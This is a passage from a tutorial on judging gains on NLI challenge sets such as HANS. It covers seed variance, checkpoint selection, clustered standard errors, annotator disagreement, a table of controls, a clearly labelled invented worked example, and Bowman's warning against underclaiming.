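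A C of 1 means the vector doesn't help. For overlap in MultiNLI, C was 1.9 for BERT before fine-tuning, 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning, and between 3.6 and 4.9 after debiasing. Debiasing thus made the clue easier to read from the vector, even though the models relied on it less in their answers. Strengthening one of the debiasing methods made the clue steadily easier to read.

The pattern had exceptions. On SNLI, two of the debiased models did better on HANS than ordinary BERT despite having lower compression for overlap. For negation in MultiNLI, the clues tended to be less readable in models that improved more.

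Mendelson and Belinkov's result rules out the assumption that a debiased model scores better on HANS because it has lost track of word overlap. The probe doesn't show that the model uses this information to choose an answer, and retaining it isn't necessarily harmful. A model may need to detect that two sentences share all their words in order to compare their structure more carefully, and Mendelson and Belinkov accept that making the overlap easier to detect may even help.

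## How should a gain on a challenge set be tested before it is believed?

Published HANS scores for ordinary BERT differ by more than ten points, so a gain after fine-tuning on challenge data means little until we know how much the score varies without that fine-tuning.

### How much do scores vary between runs?

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the smaller BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the classifier on top of BERT and in the order of the training pairs. On MultiNLI's development set, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On the HANS non-entailments that rearrange the premise's words, they differed enormously:

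| Construction | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 points |
| Prepositional phrases | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 points |
| Relative clauses | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 points |
| Conjunctions | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 points |
| Passives | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 point |
| All five | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 points |

Someone who trained one ordinary model and one with extra data could therefore see a 40-point gain on swaps even if the extra data had no effect. For the average of all five constructions, the difference between two groups of n runs has a standard deviation of 12 × √(2/n) points. Chance could plausibly explain gains of up to about twice that, which is 33 points with one run in each group, 15 with five and 7 with twenty.

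These figures apply when a researcher trains both models from the start. Inoculation fine-tunes an already trained model, so random variation in the original training run affects the scores both before and after inoculation. Researchers still need to test it on several starting models, because a model that starts at 66% has less room to improve than one that starts at 0%.

The 100 models seem to have learned different things. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that sorted them by their scores on these examples. The sorting almost exactly matched the "basin" where each model's training ended, a region of possible weights in which the training error stays low. Models in one basin made some use of syntax, while those in the other treated a sentence much like an unordered collection of words.

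Differences between runs can also be noise from the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that error rates across 1,000 runs of the smaller BERT on a paraphrase task had a standard deviation of 0.80 points. It estimates that this would fall to 0.21 with an unlimited supply of similar test examples. For the larger BERT, the standard deviation would fall only from 2.24 to 2.08, so its runs differed in quality.

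### Picking the best moment in training

Scores also fluctuate within a training run. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) found that BERT's accuracy on the numerical reasoning stress test could change dramatically between neighbouring checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), while its accuracy on MultiNLI barely changed.

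This makes the choice of checkpoint important. Zhou and colleagues normally kept the checkpoint with the best MultiNLI score. For comparison, they chose it by its score on 80% of a challenge set and tested it on the other 20%. The models never trained on any challenge examples, but their average scores rose:

| Challenge set | Checkpoint chosen on MultiNLI | Checkpoint chosen on challenge data |
|---|---|---|
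| Numerical reasoning | 41.1% | 48.2% |
| Word overlap | 59.9% | 66.0% |
| Antonyms | 62.9% | 67.2% |
| HANS | 61.6% | 64.3% |

Choosing a learning rate by the challenge score, as Liu and colleagues did in their inoculation experiments, could have a similar effect. The learning rate for the model without challenge training should be chosen the same way before the two models are compared.

### Why 30,000 examples are not 30,000 observations

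HANS has 30,000 examples, which makes its scores look very precise. If the examples were independent, an accuracy p measured on n examples would have a standard error (the typical size of its sampling error) of √(p(1 − p)/n). For an accuracy of 50% on HANS, that is √(0.25/30,000), or about 0.3 percentage points.

But the examples come from only 30 templates, and a model tends to treat examples from the same template alike. In the 100 BERT runs, average accuracy per template ranged from 0% to 100%, with a standard deviation of a little over 40 points. If we count templates instead of examples as the observations, the standard error is 40/√30, or about 7 points.

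The smaller figure is appropriate for predicting how a model would do on more sentences from the same 30 templates. A claim about syntax in general also covers other constructions, so it needs a figure closer to the larger one. Even that is only a rough guide, because McCoy and colleagues chose the templates by hand rather than at random.

The 7-point figure is also somewhat too high. Half of the templates are entailments by design, and BERT gets nearly all of those right, so much of the spread comes from the difference between the two labels. Among the 15 non-entailment templates, the standard deviation is about 17 points, so the standard error for accuracy on non-entailments is 17/√15, or about 4 points, which is still far more than 0.3.

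Often the examples in a group are only partly alike. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a formula that covers such cases:

SE²(clustered) = SE²(naive) + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ is 1 if the model gets example i right and 0 if it doesn't, and s̄ is the average. The sum covers every ordered pair of different examples from the same group. The products roughly cancel out if the answers within groups are unrelated, but if the answers within each group are always the same, each group counts as a single observation. On a reading comprehension benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller obtained a clustered standard error of 1.34 points and a naive one of 0.44. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for such calculations, most evaluations still come without error bars.

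Similar examples also explain much of the variation between runs. Let Cᵢ be 1 if a run gets example i right and 0 otherwise. Zhou and colleagues split the variance of the accuracy over N examples into two parts:

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σᵢ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σᵢ<ⱼ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

One part of the variance across runs comes from each example separately, and the other comes from examples whose answers change together. BERT's accuracy on HANS had a standard deviation of 1.51 points over ten runs, but the first part alone would give 0.10. The corresponding figures were 3.76 and 0.33 for numerical reasoning, and 0.24 and 0.18 for MultiNLI. A map of the correlations between HANS examples showed clear blocks that matched the templates.

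A gain should therefore be reported with an error bar based on the gain for each template. When Min and colleagues added pairs with swapped subjects and objects to BERT's training data, accuracy on four other HANS constructions rose by 48, 50, 36 and 12 points. The average gain is 36.5 points, with a standard error of 8.7. With only four constructions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 to 64 points. The gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size for other constructions is very uncertain.

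### When the score rises because the answers shift

HANS merges "neutral" and "contradiction" into "non-entailment", so a model that picks one of the three labels at random is right on 67% of non-entailments and 33% of entailments. BERT scored about 12% on non-entailments after ordinary training, so fine-tuning that only made it guess at random would raise this score by 55 points.

A model that is guessing answers "entailment" as often for non-entailments as for entailments, so comparing these two rates exposes guessing. On the HANS templates withheld from BERT's training data, the gap between the rates rose from 9 points to 29, so BERT had become better at telling the labels apart.

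The score can also depend on how researchers merge "neutral" and "contradiction" into one label. Suppose a model gives "entailment" a probability of 0.40, "neutral" 0.35 and "contradiction" 0.25. Taking the most probable of the three labels gives "entailment", but adding the other two first gives the merged label 0.60. McCoy and colleagues found that the choice of method made little difference, since their models almost always gave one label more than half of the probability, but it could matter for a less confident model.

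Sometimes a model separates two kinds of example but has its threshold in the wrong place. For example, it might give every true entailment an "entailment" probability of 0.99 and every non-entailment 0.90. It would then label everything "entailment" and score 50%. Fine-tuning could raise this to 100% just by moving the threshold to 0.95.

A measure called AUC can detect this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen entailment gets a higher "entailment" score than a randomly chosen non-entailment. In this example it is 100% before and after fine-tuning. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used AUC as a check on centred accuracy, which also corrects for a preferred answer.

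### When people disagree about the label

A challenge score can also rise because the model learns how the dataset's creators settled doubtful cases. To study how common such cases are, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, took about 100 pairs from each of five datasets and asked 50 people per pair to rate on a slider how likely the hypothesis was.

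In 20% of the pairs, the ratings formed a substantial second cluster, whereas noise alone should produce a single cluster around the right answer. Models with more than one cluster also generally predicted held-out ratings better. People disagreed, for example, about whether swatting something has to be forceful, and whether someone who "confesses that" something happened must be telling the truth.

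In a separate experiment, the variance of the ratings rose with the amount of context, from 0.34 for single words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for a paragraph followed by a sentence. Longer texts also take more effort to read, which may account for some of the increase.

In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 labels for each SNLI and MultiNLI pair in a dataset called ChaosNLI. They chose pairs on which only three of the original five labels agreed. In one pair, the premise describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The official label was entailment, but 93 of the 100 people chose neutral.

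Models' accuracy fell from about 90% on the pairs where people agreed most to about 50% on those where they agreed least. Some of these errors may be reasonable answers. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 of Llama 3.1 405B's errors on MultiNLI and found at least some room for interpretation in every one.

Suppose people split 60 to 40 on a fifth of the pairs in a challenge set and agree on the rest, and the official label always follows the majority. A typical person would score 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 92%. If fine-tuning takes a model from 92% to 99%, the model has probably learned the dataset's conventions rather than a skill that people have and it lacked. Several people should label a sample of the challenge set so that researchers can report the gain separately for pairs on which the labelers agree.

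### What each control can rule out

Each of the following controls tests a different explanation for a gain:

| Control | Explanation it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Several runs with different random seeds | One run was lucky | Shortcuts that every run learns |
| The same amount of ordinary NLI data, with checkpoints chosen in the same way | Any further training would have helped | Shortcuts in the challenge data |
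| A hypothesis-only classifier trained on the challenge set | The hypothesis gives the label away | Clues that involve both sentences |
| Simple rules applied to both sentences | An easy rule solves the challenge set | Rules that nobody has thought of |
| Held-out words | The model memorised words | Rules tied to the templates |
| Held-out templates | The model learned rules for particular templates | Habits of the person or program behind them |
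| A second dataset for the same phenomenon | The gain is specific to one dataset | Clues that both datasets share |
| The original test set, with results for each label | The model lost its original skill or stopped using a label | Losses on other kinds of data |
| Newly written examples | The model had already seen the test | Shortcuts that also work on the new examples |

The first four checks need no new test examples and can save a lot of work. If a three-line rule solves the challenge set, a high score on it isn't evidence that a model has learned anything harder than that rule.

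Testing on held-out words and templates is useful only if they differ from the training data in a way that matters for the phenomenon. In experiments by Rozen and colleagues, BERT did almost perfectly on new templates with numbers, and its failure to generalize appeared only when the numbers came from a new range.

Training on the same challenge data can affect different models' accuracy on the original test set differently. When McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like examples to MultiNLI, BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI rose from 84.1% to 84.4%, while Decomposable Attention's fell from 72.4% to 66.0%.

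### An invented example

This case and all its figures are invented. A researcher wants to know whether an encoder trained on MultiNLI can learn to follow the order of events. She writes 20 templates, half with "before" in the premise and half with "after":

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse left before the guard arrived | The guard arrived after the nurse left | Entailment |
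| The nurse left before the guard arrived | The guard arrived before the nurse left | Non-entailment |

A program generates 500 test examples from each template. The model labels almost all of them "entailment" and scores 53%. After fine-tuning on 500 other examples, it scores 90%. The naive standard error is at most half a percentage point, so the 37-point gain looks beyond doubt.

She repeats the experiment with ten seeds, and the average gain is 31 points. Luck explains part of the gain in her first run, but not these 31 points. A hypothesis-only classifier scores 50%, as it should.

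Then she tries simple rules and finds that she can score 100% by answering "entailment" whenever the hypothesis replaces "before" with "after", or the reverse. The rule works because all her hypotheses swap the premise's two events. She writes new hypotheses on which the rule always fails. "Before the guard arrived, the nurse left" keeps "before" and is entailed, while "After the guard arrived, the nurse left" changes it to "after" and is not entailed. The model's accuracy on these was 57% before fine-tuning and is 24% afterwards, so it has largely learned the rule.

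She also asks five people to label a sample. They disagree about a template that produces "The teacher stopped the boy before he fell", because the boy may never have fallen, so she replaces the template.

For her second attempt, she uses both kinds of hypothesis equally often, which reduces the rule's score to 50%. She keeps eight templates out of fine-tuning and finds 600 pairs about event order that other researchers took from news reports. The table shows averages over ten runs.

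| Test | Before | After 500 more MultiNLI pairs | After 500 challenge pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar templates, new words | 55% | 58% | 86% |
| Held-out templates | 54% | 57% | 74% |
| News pairs | 62% | 63% | 69% |
| MultiNLI | 84.2% | 84.2% | 83.7% |

The last two columns give the fairest comparison, since both models had the same amount of further training. The challenge pairs add 28 points on familiar templates, 17 on held-out templates and 6 on the news pairs, and lower the MultiNLI score by half a point.

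The gains on the eight held-out templates have a standard deviation of 14 points. The standard error is therefore 14/√8, or about 5 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the mean gain runs from about 5 to 29 points.

For the news pairs, she follows Miller's advice to compare the two models example by example. In a typical run, the model trained on challenge pairs gets 66 pairs right that the other gets wrong, and 30 wrong that the other gets right. The gain is (66 − 30)/600 = 6%, with a standard error of:

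√(66 + 30 − 36²/600) / 600 ≈ 1.6 points

Treating the scores as if they came from two separate sets of pairs would give 2.7 points. Comparing the models on the same pairs is more precise because both models get many of the same pairs right or wrong.

The researcher can conclude that the model learned something about "before" and "after" that is useful outside her templates. But the gain on the news pairs was only about a sixth of her first result. Newly written pairs would add little if the encoder is older than both datasets. They would matter for an LLM whose pre-training data might include the news pairs. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis addressed this problem with 368 new pairs.

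### The opposite mistake

Researchers can also dismiss a model too readily. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, criticises papers that make current systems look less capable than they are, often by citing the failures of older ones.

One of his examples is Adversarial SQuAD. The best single-answer system in the original 2017 study, an ensemble of several models, had an F1 score of 39 on the harder version of the challenge. Two years later XLNet reached 69, which halved the gap to a perfect score. Yet papers continued to cite the 2017 result as evidence about "current" deep learning.

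Analysing a model takes time, so some delay between its release and published analysis is hard to avoid. Bowman looked at ten randomly chosen papers from the analysis track of a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT. The delay matters when newer models behave differently. On a small test of common-sense reasoning about pronouns, BERT scored slightly below chance, while DeBERTa, which researchers can analyse with nearly the same code, scored 96%.

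The same caution applies to HANS, where BERT's near-zero scores on some constructions are good evidence about BERT trained on MultiNLI, but not about GPT-4, which did far better. Bowman's examples of strong models are now old too.

He also warns against treating scores on adversarial datasets such as ANLI as measures of ability. If a model makes any errors, someone can collect them into a test on which it scores 0%. Because people disagree about some labels, one could even build such a test for a careful human annotator.

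Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best current models, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. He does not ask for the same when a model succeeds, because developers try to preserve successes and eliminate failures in the next generation of models.

Strict controls can also lead to underclaiming, especially when the test is small. Suppose the researcher in the invented example had only 100 news pairs, and the true gain was still 6 points. The standard error would be about 4 points, and she would fail to find a statistically significant gain more often than not. To conclude that the model had learned only her templates, she would need a test large enough to detect a gain of that size.
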